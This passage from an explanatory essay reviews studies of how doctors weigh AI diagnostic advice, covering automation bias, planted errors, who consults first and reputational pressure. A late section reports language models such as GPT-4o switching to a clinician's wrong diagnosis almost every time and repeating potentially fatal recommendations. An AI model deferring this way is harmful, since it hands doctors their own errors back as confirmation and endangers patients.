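| Were right when they rejected it | 42% | 47% | 17% |

The professors were the hardest to persuade. This protected them from the AI's few mistakes, but they also rejected more than a fifth of the recommendations that would have corrected their own. The senior residents accepted more of the good advice than the juniors did, and apparently less of the bad. They ended up more accurate than the professors. When the juniors overruled the AI, they were wrong five times out of six.

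The figures for wrong advice rest on only two, five and nine acceptances, all involving the same five photographs, so the differences in that row could easily be due to chance. The test was also easier for the AI than clinical practice would be. Yi and colleagues kept only photographs on which two experienced otologists had independently agreed, which probably removed the hardest ones, and the AI had learnt from photographs labelled in the same way. They also left out healthy ears, so every ear in the "neither" group had something else wrong with it. The doctors' most common mistake was to give such an ear one of the two main diagnoses. Some of the corrections may therefore show doctors learning the otologists' criteria for those diagnoses, which is less impressive than learning to recognise a disease.

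### Do less experienced doctors gain most?

In the ear study, accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for the professors, 29 for the senior residents and 32 for the juniors, and the gap between professors and juniors shrank from 24 points to 3. But the juniors started with the most errors to correct, and the senior residents made better use of the AI, correcting 89% of their errors with it, compared with 79% for the juniors and 75% for the professors.

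Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found a similar narrowing with much less persuasion. Twenty-two endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They looked for cancer or its precursors. An AI laid a heat map over any area it flagged as suspicious. The paper classifies 1,034 pairs of judgements, each with one made without the AI and one made with it. The AI was right in 85% of the pairs.

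The endoscopists corrected 91 errors and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones, about three to one, compared with eight to one in the ear study. By these counts, non-experts' accuracy rose from 68% to 75% and experts' from 71% to 74%, so the non-experts caught up. The paper reports only four experts, though the number of judgements it attributes to them would fit six.

The endoscopists were bad at telling good advice from bad. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed to the right answer in 86 of 240 cases (36%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they changed to a wrong answer in 20 of 70 (29%). For all the doctors in the ear study, the equivalent figures are about 85% and 30%. Non-expert endoscopists accepted right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice (38% against 29%). Experts accepted 28% of each, so on this evidence their experience didn't help them choose,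 although the figure for wrong advice comes from just 18 cases. Experts were also more confident than non-experts, whether or not they performed better. When the researchers asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI, many could say only that it "did not feel right".

The doctors could perhaps have made more use of whether the heat map flickered. It stayed on the screen steadily in 82% of the successful corrections but in only 38% of the changes for the worse. Flickering seems to have been a sign that the case was hard for the AI too.

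The study's tables show that endoscopists changed 31 of 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, or about 4%. The abstract gives this figure as 9%, but that is 11 of the 122 changes in diagnosis. In those 11 cases the AI had agreed with the endoscopist's correct answer. Roser and colleagues attribute them to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer's advice. Ordinary variation between viewings seems likelier, as in the ear study, because aversion would not normally lead someone to abandon a diagnosis just because the computer agreed with it.

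Professors and residents differ in age, confidence and much else, so a cleaner comparison looks at the same doctors on more and less familiar cases. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 fictional patients. The physicians then saw a plan from Gemini, Google's AI model, and could revise their own. The table shows how often their plans matched published clinical guidance.

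| Type of case | Before the AI | After the AI | Plans left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 61% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Emergency or hospital | 52% | 73% | 13.5% |
| Specialist | 30% | 60% | 7.5% |

The physicians revised their plans most, and gained most, on the specialist cases, where they knew least. Of those 53 cases, 22 plans moved to a better grade and only one to a worse grade. Of the 95 primary care cases, 16 plans improved and five got worse.

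These plans covered tests and treatment as well as the diagnosis, though, and much of the improvement came from adding things the physician had left out. Adding a blood test is a much smaller concession than giving up a diagnosis, so the low rates of unchanged plans can't be compared with the acceptance rates for ears or gullets. Another Gemini model graded the plans. It had agreed closely with physicians when grading plans written by AI, but it may not have fairly graded the briefer notes that doctors tend to write.

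The largest study of the question found no advantage for inexperienced radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment that revealed automation neglect. They measured each radiologist's error as the difference between the radiologist's probability and the specialists', on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's effect ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. This range is wide relative to the radiologists' average errors without the AI, which ran only from 6 to 14.

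Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools each failed to predict which radiologists would benefit. When Yu and colleagues combined all three, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09. Radiologists' accuracy without the AI didn't reliably predict the benefit either.

Yu and colleagues also show how easily a study can find a link between low skill and large benefit from AI by accident. Suppose two radiologists are equally good and would each get 80% of cases right in the long run. On one set of X-rays, the first is unlucky and scores 74%, while the second is lucky and scores 86%. Both then read the same X-rays with a useless AI and score 80%. The AI seems to have raised the first radiologist's score by 6 points and lowered the second's by 6, though it had no effect on either. Statisticians call this regression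 to the mean. To avoid it, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided skill on some patients and the benefit of the AI on others. When they deliberately skipped this precaution, they found a strong and highly significant link, but it was no longer significant when they took the precaution.

Any claim that AI helps weak doctors most is suspect if the researchers ranked the doctors by the same readings they used to measure improvement. The ear and Barrett's studies avoid this problem because they grouped doctors by seniority or expertise, though they are small. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several papers in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of its experience groups contained a single reader.

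Differences in how far the AI outperformed the doctors probably explain most of the disagreement between these studies. The ear program was right 95% of the time, so a doctor who always copied it would have reached 95%, and the least accurate doctors had the most to gain. The chest X-ray program was much closer in accuracy to the radiologists it advised, and on average they gained nothing from it, so there was little average benefit for experience to predict. The accuracy of the AI's prediction for the patient in question did predict the benefit.

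An AI can do the most harm to the best readers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of older computer-aided detection. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. If the ranking and the comparison used the same readings, chance could account for part of that pattern. But it makes sense that a weak AI would harm strong readers more, since they have more correct judgements to lose.

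Years of practice are a poor measure of attention skill and comprehension skill, the two skills that matter in Li and colleagues' model. A radiologist with twenty years' practice might judge calcium specks superbly but, at the end of a long list, overlook more of them than a rested colleague would. In the model, her good judgement makes her harder to persuade, while her weaker attention makes her easier to persuade with an unexplained verdict, so the model makes no general prediction about experience. It fits the ear study, where the middle group accepted the most advice, but it would have fitted almost any other order too. Yu and colleagues measured skill directly, but their single error score mixes misses with misjudgements, so it can't show the separate effect of each skill.

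### When the AI is wrong

A good AI makes few mistakes, so researchers studying how doctors respond to such mistakes usually have to plant some. In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which was presented as an AI's but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

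| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all levels of experience did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced did much better, although even the very experienced got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that exaggerated the danger.

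These figures don't measure persuasion, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms without the AI. The two columns also cover different mammograms, and some of those with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway. The first column shows that even when the AI's suggestion was correct, every group gave a different rating about a fifth of the time.

A later experiment in Milan did record initial diagnoses. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI. The researchers had shifted the AI's rating by one category in 30% of cases. When the radiologists saw a shifted rating after making their own, they gave up a correct first impression in 61 of 180 cases, or 34%. The rate was 38% for the least experienced pair and 28% for the most experienced.

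When the radiologists also saw a heat map, the overall rate fell to 17%, unlike in the experiments where explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. But the radiologists saw the heat maps in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so familiarity may have helped. A shift of one category is also a small error, and half of the women in the test had cancer, which makes these rates a poor guide to daily screening.

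Experience protected readers from AI errors more fully in a study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from 30 readings.

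An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer, and experience seems to offer little protection against this. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers viewed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. Readers found a median of 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

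The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of 14 healthy cases that the AI marked when they read without it, and 39% when they read with it. One explanation is that a low suspicion score may reassure a reader who was already worried about a spot. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out something on it without the AI, but only two did with it.

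The readers' search seems to have changed too little to account for the missed cancers, although Pesapane explains them that way in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a fall of 6%, while their sensitivity fell by nearly half. It is more plausible that they saw many of these cancers and took the absence of a mark as evidence that what they saw was harmless. If so, the missing marks mostly damaged their judgement, and telling readers to look everywhere would not repair it.

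The problem extends beyond images. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians why fictional patients were struggling to breathe. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing clinicians the biased model's explanations didn't significantly reduce the harm.

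Doctors may follow wrong advice because nobody has taught them how AI fails. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, recruited in 2025, who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference works. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

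Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The two groups named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively.

The average of 73.3% understates the effect of the errors because half of the cases came with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the other group did, they would have scored about 62% on the three cases with flawed advice. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. No group worked without AI, so the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not that it is worse than none. It also doesn't show that the training was useless, because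 every participant had taken the course.

Doctors can also keep the right diagnosis but let the AI's mistake change how they manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave radiology residents wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where the residents rated the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to suit the estimate. The opposite combination, a wrong rating with the right management, occurred in only 4.3%. A study that records only diagnoses would count the first group as cases where the doctor resisted the AI's error.

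### Neglecting an AI and following its mistakes

These results seem to conflict with automation neglect. If radiologists give an AI about a quarter of the weight it warrants, its mistakes should do little harm.

This is partly because a small change in a doctor's estimate can change her decision when she is already close to her threshold for acting. The radiologist in the earlier example follows up any patient with more than a one in three chance of disease, and multiplies the odds by only 1.6 when the AI's prediction should multiply them by 6. If she starts at 30%, she moves to about 41% and orders a follow-up. If she starts at 10%, she moves to 15% and does nothing, although the correct figure is 40%. She badly underweights the AI in both cases, but it still changes her decision about the first patient, and if it is wrong about that patient, she follows its mistake.

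The term "automation bias" is also used too loosely in these experiments. It is often applied to any doctor who goes along with a wrong recommendation, whereas giving an AI too much weight means relying on it more than its record justifies. The ear program was right in about 89% of the cases where it and a doctor disagreed. A doctor with nothing else to go on should have accepted every recommendation, and would therefore have followed all the wrong ones. To show that doctors give an AI too much weight, an experiment has to show that they would have done better by relying on it less.

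By that test, the doctors in the ear and Barrett's studies relied on the AI too little. In the ear study, they rejected between 64 and 69 correct recommendations and accepted 16 wrong ones. In the Barrett's study, endoscopists kept a wrong diagnosis 154 times when the AI was right and abandoned a correct one 20 times when the AI was wrong. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation, because the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors were with its help.

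Experiments with planted errors give the opposite impression largely because they contain so many errors. After ten mammograms with correct suggestions, Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the rest. Qazi and colleagues gave their second group wrong suggestions in half of the cases. Doctors who have just seen ten correct suggestions, or who know ChatGPT as generally capable, have no reason to expect an error rate this high. Some of their apparent credulity is a sensible estimate of the AI's reliability that the researchers made wrong by planting errors.

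That defence is only partial, because doctors make both mistakes outside such experiments too. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that in a breast screening trial of nearly 55,000 Swedish women, radiologists tended to agree too much with an AI's false alarms and too little with its correct ones. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more or less can't fix both mistakes, because more trust would mean accepting more false alarms along with the real cancers, and less would mean missing more cancers.

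Doctors are not clearly more easily misled by computers than by each other. In the breast screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, when the first opinion was wrong, a second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a human. In the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, labelling advice as coming from an AI did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy.

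The value of a doctor's ability to spot bad advice depends on how often the advice is bad. If radiologists' accuracy with correct and with incorrect suggestions stayed as it was in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists using an AI that is right 70% of the time would rate 71% of mammograms correctly, and inexperienced ones 62%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the figures would be 80% and 77%, and the advantage of experience would shrink from more than nine points to less than four. On these assumptions, a more accurate AI is a substitute for this part of a radiologist's skill. But inexperienced radiologists might check a more reliable AI even less. They would then miss a larger share of its mistakes, and experience would keep more of its value.

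## Who goes first: the order of doctor and AI

If a radiologist sees the AI's mark before reading the mammogram, she has no initial diagnosis to revise, so the mark can influence her, but this isn't persuasion in Li and colleagues' sense.

A perfect Bayesian would arrive at the same odds of cancer whether she saw the AI's result before or after making her own reading. Her clear reading multiplies the odds by 0.22 and the AI's mark multiplies them by 8, and the product is the same in either order. If the order affects real diagnoses, it must change how doctors examine the evidence, how they weigh it, or what information the AI receives.

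The usual worry is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first opinion. A radiologist who reads a mammogram before seeing the AI's mark searches the whole image and forms her own judgement, but once she has called it clear, she may defend that reading against good advice. If she sees the mark first, she has no reading to defend, but she may neglect the rest of the image and interpret an ambiguous shadow to fit the mark.

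Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, express anchoring as a formula. If a second opinion $x'$ contradicts a first opinion $x$, the doctor switches to $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\Pr(x')\,\Pr(x\mid x')}{\Pr(x)\,\Pr(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

Here $\Pr(x')$ is the chance that $x'$ is true before anyone has examined the patient, and $\Pr(x\mid x')$ is the chance that the first reader says $x$ when $x'$ is true. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a specialist and an AI each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The specialist thinks a patient is healthy and the AI disagrees. If the specialist went first, she switches with probability (0.2 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.1), or 50%. If the AI went first, her negative reading always prevails under the same formula.

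In this model of anchoring, the doctor's and the AI's opinions each count for more when they come second, which is odd because anchoring usually favors the first opinion. In an early experiment with radiologists, however, the AI's opinion counted for more when it came first.

### Radiologists who saw the AI before or after deciding

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays of 40 dogs and say which of 33 abnormalities each image showed. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then revealed the AI's output and could revise. The AI gave a confidence level for each abnormality, and a red triangle appeared if it reached 60%.

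The radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 71% of the abnormalities it flagged, compared with 65% for those who committed to their own reading first. A sharper test compares abnormalities just below and just above the AI's 60% cut-off. An abnormality rated 62% is not much more likely to be real than one rated 58%, but only the first gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the abnormalities just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who committed first. This second group hardly revised anything, so most of its 15-point jump must reflect real differences between the images. The first group's jump was 13 points larger, and the triangle itself probably accounts for much of that difference.

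The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The German radiologists, by comparison, accepted 48% of their alerts. Ignoring most of this AI's flags may have been sensible, because only 52% of all its flags were correct, and a flag on something that a radiologist had considered and not reported was probably wrong more often than right.

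Seeing the AI's answer first made the radiologists agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. On the abnormalities where experts' verdicts were most reliable, radiologists who saw the AI first were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who gave their own answer first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Overall accuracy was 91% and 90%, but this measure is not very informative because answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%.

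The order made little difference when the AI flagged abnormalities that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of those flags if they saw the AI's findings first and 65% if they committed to their own reading first. For less urgent abnormalities, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists examined the dangerous possibilities carefully in either case.

Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's took no longer on average than those who saw it from the start, but they said the AI had helped with only 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the other group.

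Two later experiments tested doctors who treat people. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their initial diagnosis, less accurate when it came with the patient's information, and least accurate with no AI advice. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice studied the patient's information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasons, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

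*The Devil's Advocate* found more mixed results among 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation specialists), who diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos using both orders. Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's helped with cases of medium difficulty but could reduce performance on hard ones. The paper attributes this to resistance, as experts who have just given an opinion may take a contradiction as a threat to their professional identity. Seeing the AI's diagnosis from the start provoked less resistance but risked automation bias on simpler cases.

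The type of advice may partly explain why the results of these experiments differ. A physician who has committed to a diagnosis can compare her reasons with the AI's if she can read them. The veterinary radiologists saw only percentages and triangles, which gave them little reason to reconsider a reading they had finished.

### From a chatbot to a "teammate"

A doctor who uses a chatbot normally chooses when to consult it and what to ask. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The chatbot alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

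Each case was scored out of 19 points, with 12 for listing evidence for and against three possible diagnoses and only 2 for the final diagnosis, so a physician who knows the answer but writes tersely can score lower than a chatbot that fills in every box thoroughly. The gap in diagnostic skill may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. Dai and Singh write that the physicians often dismissed the chatbot's recommendations when these contradicted their initial diagnoses. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test this explanation or the alternatives, poor prompting and anchoring.

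In response to this result, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration, described in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They used a long prompt, without retraining the model, to make it analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and invite discussion. Seventy physicians used it on the same six cases, with the same scoring.

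In one workflow, 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI, read its five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

In both workflows, the AI could produce a table that combined the two analyses. The table showed whether each possible diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, and summarised the evidence for and against it. The physician could then question the AI about any of the diagnoses. In one exchange, a physician objected that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, and the AI conceded the point.

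Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI went second and 85% when it went first. The AI alone scored a median of 89.5% and a mean of 87%. Physicians did significantly better with the AI in either order than with conventional resources. They scored 3 points higher when the AI went first than when it went second, but the confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6, so the order may have made no difference to the overall score.

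The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care most directly. In the other group, seeing the AI's response raised the score on these parts in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12. Many of these changes were worth a single point, though, and may only have involved a better choice of test.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement on the earlier trial, but their evidence is indirect. Both workflows included the combined table, so the trial can't isolate the table's effect, and the physicians had more experience with chatbots than those tested a year earlier. The 75% baseline comes from the initial answers of the group that saw the AI second. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the rise to 82% could come from taking a second look.

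### Reviewing the AI's answer or working beside it

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared the two orders on harder cases. Their agent, PULSE, combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 57% of 82 reports of rare hormonal diseases. Junior specialists working alone did so in 35%, residents in 23% and one senior specialist in 66%.

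Five junior specialists worked *serially*. They diagnosed each case alone, then read PULSE's output and could revise their diagnosis. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked *concurrently*, with PULSE's output available from the start.

The five serial specialists each corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, and each changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones at a lower rate. Together they began with 142 correct diagnoses out of 410. Correcting at least 35% of the other 268 should have brought them to about 237, but their reported final accuracies amount to at most 223 correct diagnoses. They must therefore have abandoned at least 14 of their initial correct diagnoses, or about one in ten.

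Specialists' final accuracy was similar in the two workflows, at 48–56% in the serial one and 45–60% in the concurrent one. The residents who worked concurrently reached 49–62%, more than double the accuracy of other residents working alone, but that doesn't mean they learned more. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, a paper on medical training, recommends that learners reason through a case before consulting AI, because otherwise they may only check its suggestions. It did not test this proposal.

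The serial doctors' results correlated more closely with PULSE's (0.72 to 0.88) than the concurrent doctors' did (0.29 to 0.75). Each serial doctor was right where PULSE was wrong, or wrong where PULSE was right, in 6–15% of cases, compared with 12–37% for each concurrent doctor. The reverse happened with the dogs' X-rays, where the radiologists who committed first agreed with the AI less.

Confidence could explain the reversal. A junior specialist guessing at a rare disease has little reason to keep her first answer, especially when PULSE is right much more often than she is. The veterinary radiologists had more reason to keep theirs, because they were reading familiar kinds of images with an AI whose flags were wrong almost half the time. The serial doctors also had a separate step just for considering PULSE's answer, whereas the concurrent doctors were still working through the case. But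 the comparison involves only 11 doctors, and all the residents were in one group, so differences between the doctors may account for some of the result.

### Changes of mind that the advice didn't cause

An experiment with family doctors in England supports the idea that confidence matters. It also shows how easily researchers can mistake revisions that doctors would have made anyway for effects of advice. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), 194 doctors read short descriptions of two patients, one with chest pain and one with breathlessness. They wrote an initial diagnosis for each and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one patient, they then saw a list of about 20 possible diagnoses, which the researchers presented as coming from a decision aid. Finally, the doctors received further information, such as physical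 examination results, and gave a final diagnosis.

The doctors changed their initial diagnosis 48% of the time. The rate was 50.0% with the suggestions and 46.9% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the changes evidently came from the new information about the patient rather than from the suggestions. Adding a second diagnosis to the first also counted as a change, so a change did not always mean abandoning the original diagnosis.

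Initial certainty had a much clearer effect. Each extra point on the scale reduced the odds of a changed diagnosis by about 20%. In a second experiment, with 248 doctors and further information that favoured no particular diagnosis, each point reduced the odds by about 32%. The suggestions again made no significant difference. Doctors changed their diagnosis 15% of the time with them and 19% without them.

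Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that doctors who found their own diagnosis on the list took it as confirmation. To test this, they recruited new doctors and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Among doctors who had initially chosen that diagnosis, 18.9% changed their minds, compared with 9.4% when the list included it and 18.0% when there was no list. A list meant to make doctors consider alternatives may therefore have made some of them less likely to change their diagnosis, even though it also named 11 other possibilities.

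Earlier studies from the same research group found that suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them at the very start of a consultation, before testing their own ideas. In the newer experiments, doctors had to write down a diagnosis and a certainty rating before they saw the list. Kourtidis and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may have made doctors less willing to change their diagnosis. The earlier studies also used much richer cases and offered better rewards, so the order is only one possible explanation for the difference in results.

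### When the doctor persuades the AI

A chatbot can change its answer when a doctor tells it her opinion, even if nobody asks it to agree, whereas a program that reads mammograms gives the same result whatever the radiologist thinks.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the prompt told the AI to disregard the physician's answers when making its own analysis. In a sample of cases where the AI had received those answers, its list still contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Physicians who answered before the AI thus received a less independent second opinion, which could help explain why the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

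*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in 21 configurations of eight language models, using 61 published hospital cases and simulated clinicians. When the models received misleading notes from a clinician who had missed the right diagnosis, they listed that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the drop was almost 30 points. Notes from an expert raised the average by 20.4 points, but they contained the right diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it.

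The notes also influenced recommendations for tests and treatment. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the bad recommendations in the misleading notes that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

In another test, each model chose a diagnosis and a simulated clinician then argued for a different one. In some cases the model was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, and in others the model was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The table shows how often five of the configurations switched diagnoses.

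| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with extra reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |
| Qwen3 with extra reasoning | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |

GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 79% of the time even when the alternative was one that an expert wouldn't have considered. The effect of giving reasons varied by model. GPT-5 without extra reasoning switched to a wrong diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for it and 17% when the clinician only asserted it. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 43% with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have examined explicit reasons critically but treated a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement.

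The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for a model switching to the doctor's answer, which measures how much she can learn from persuading it. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, and one of them is right, with equal odds for each. If the doctor argues her case and GPT-4o switches to her answer, the chance that she is right rises from 50% to 51%. If GPT-5 with extra reasoning switches, the chance rises to about 80%.

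A doctor who doesn't know this may treat both agreements as confirmation. With GPT-4o, she would be counting her own opinion twice, an extreme case of signal dependence neglect. A second opinion is meant to catch mistakes in the first, but a model that always yields to the doctor will repeat hers, so only what it concluded before she argued with it is useful evidence.

A model that rarely changes its diagnosis has a different weakness, because when it doesn't switch, that is only weak evidence that the doctor is wrong. GPT-5 with extra reasoning kept its wrong diagnosis in nearly three quarters of the cases where the clinician was right. In the even-odds example, its failure to switch lowers the chance that the doctor is right only from 50% to about 44%. These figures come from scripted arguments with models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact ratios may not apply to real conversations or newer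 models.

Instructions can reduce the problem. When the simulated clinician's notes began with a statement of uncertainty, GPT-5 without extra reasoning recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones. Lopez and colleagues also recommend that doctors whose model tends to defer to them ask for its diagnoses before giving their own. But a doctor who reads the model's list first risks anchoring on it herself.

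Software can avoid both kinds of anchoring by having the AI analyse the case without the doctor's opinion, store the result and reveal it only after she has recorded her own diagnosis. The safety net in German breast screening already works this way. Patients may like this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read descriptions of medical consultations said, without prompting, that they preferred the physician to form an assessment before receiving the AI's help. Doctors may be less keen, because a record of their initial diagnoses also shows how often they were wrong.

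## Reputation and legal liability

A hospital that stores a doctor's initial and final diagnoses has a record of every time she deferred to the AI. Her department head might see that record as a sign of good sense, or as evidence that the AI understands the images better than she does. A doctor who fears the second interpretation may keep a diagnosis she no longer believes.

In Li and colleagues' model, hiding the AI's reasons can only hurt a doctor who cares solely about accuracy. But when they add a career concern, the economists' term for the wish to appear competent, hiding the reasons can make her diagnoses more accurate.

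### Copying the better doctor

This version of the model has two kinds of radiologist, who notice findings equally well. A skilled one always knows which finding matters, so her comprehension skill is 1. A less skilled one is wrong about which finding matters more often than the AI is.

Each radiologist knows whether she is skilled, but her evaluator does not. The evaluator starts with a probability of $\tau$, the share of radiologists who are skilled, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The evidence is the radiologist's findings, which finding she thinks matters, both of her diagnoses, and the same AI output she sees. The radiologist cares only about how likely the evaluator thinks it is that she is skilled.

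Suppose 30% of radiologists are skilled and the mammogram shows specks but no visible mass. The radiologist and the AI have the same information. She calls the patient healthy because she thinks the mass is the deciding sign, while the AI treats the specks as decisive and recommends a cancer diagnosis.

If the AI shows its reasons, everyone can see that this is a comprehension difference. For the patient's sake, a skilled radiologist should keep her diagnosis, because she knows she is right about the mass, and a less skilled one should follow the AI, whose judgement is better than hers. But if both did so, their choices would reveal to the evaluator which of them was skilled. The less skilled radiologist therefore keeps her diagnosis too, because changing it would reduce the evaluator's estimate of her chance of being skilled from 30% to zero. Since both kinds of radiologist now act alike,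 the evaluator learns nothing and the estimate stays at 30%.

If the AI shows only its verdict, nobody can tell whether it found a mass. Li and colleagues assume that the AI is good enough for its verdict alone to persuade even the skilled radiologist, through the averaging effect. She changes her diagnosis because she may have overlooked something. The less skilled radiologist can now do the same without embarrassment. The evaluator's estimate again stays at 30%, but this time a radiologist who resisted would look unskilled.

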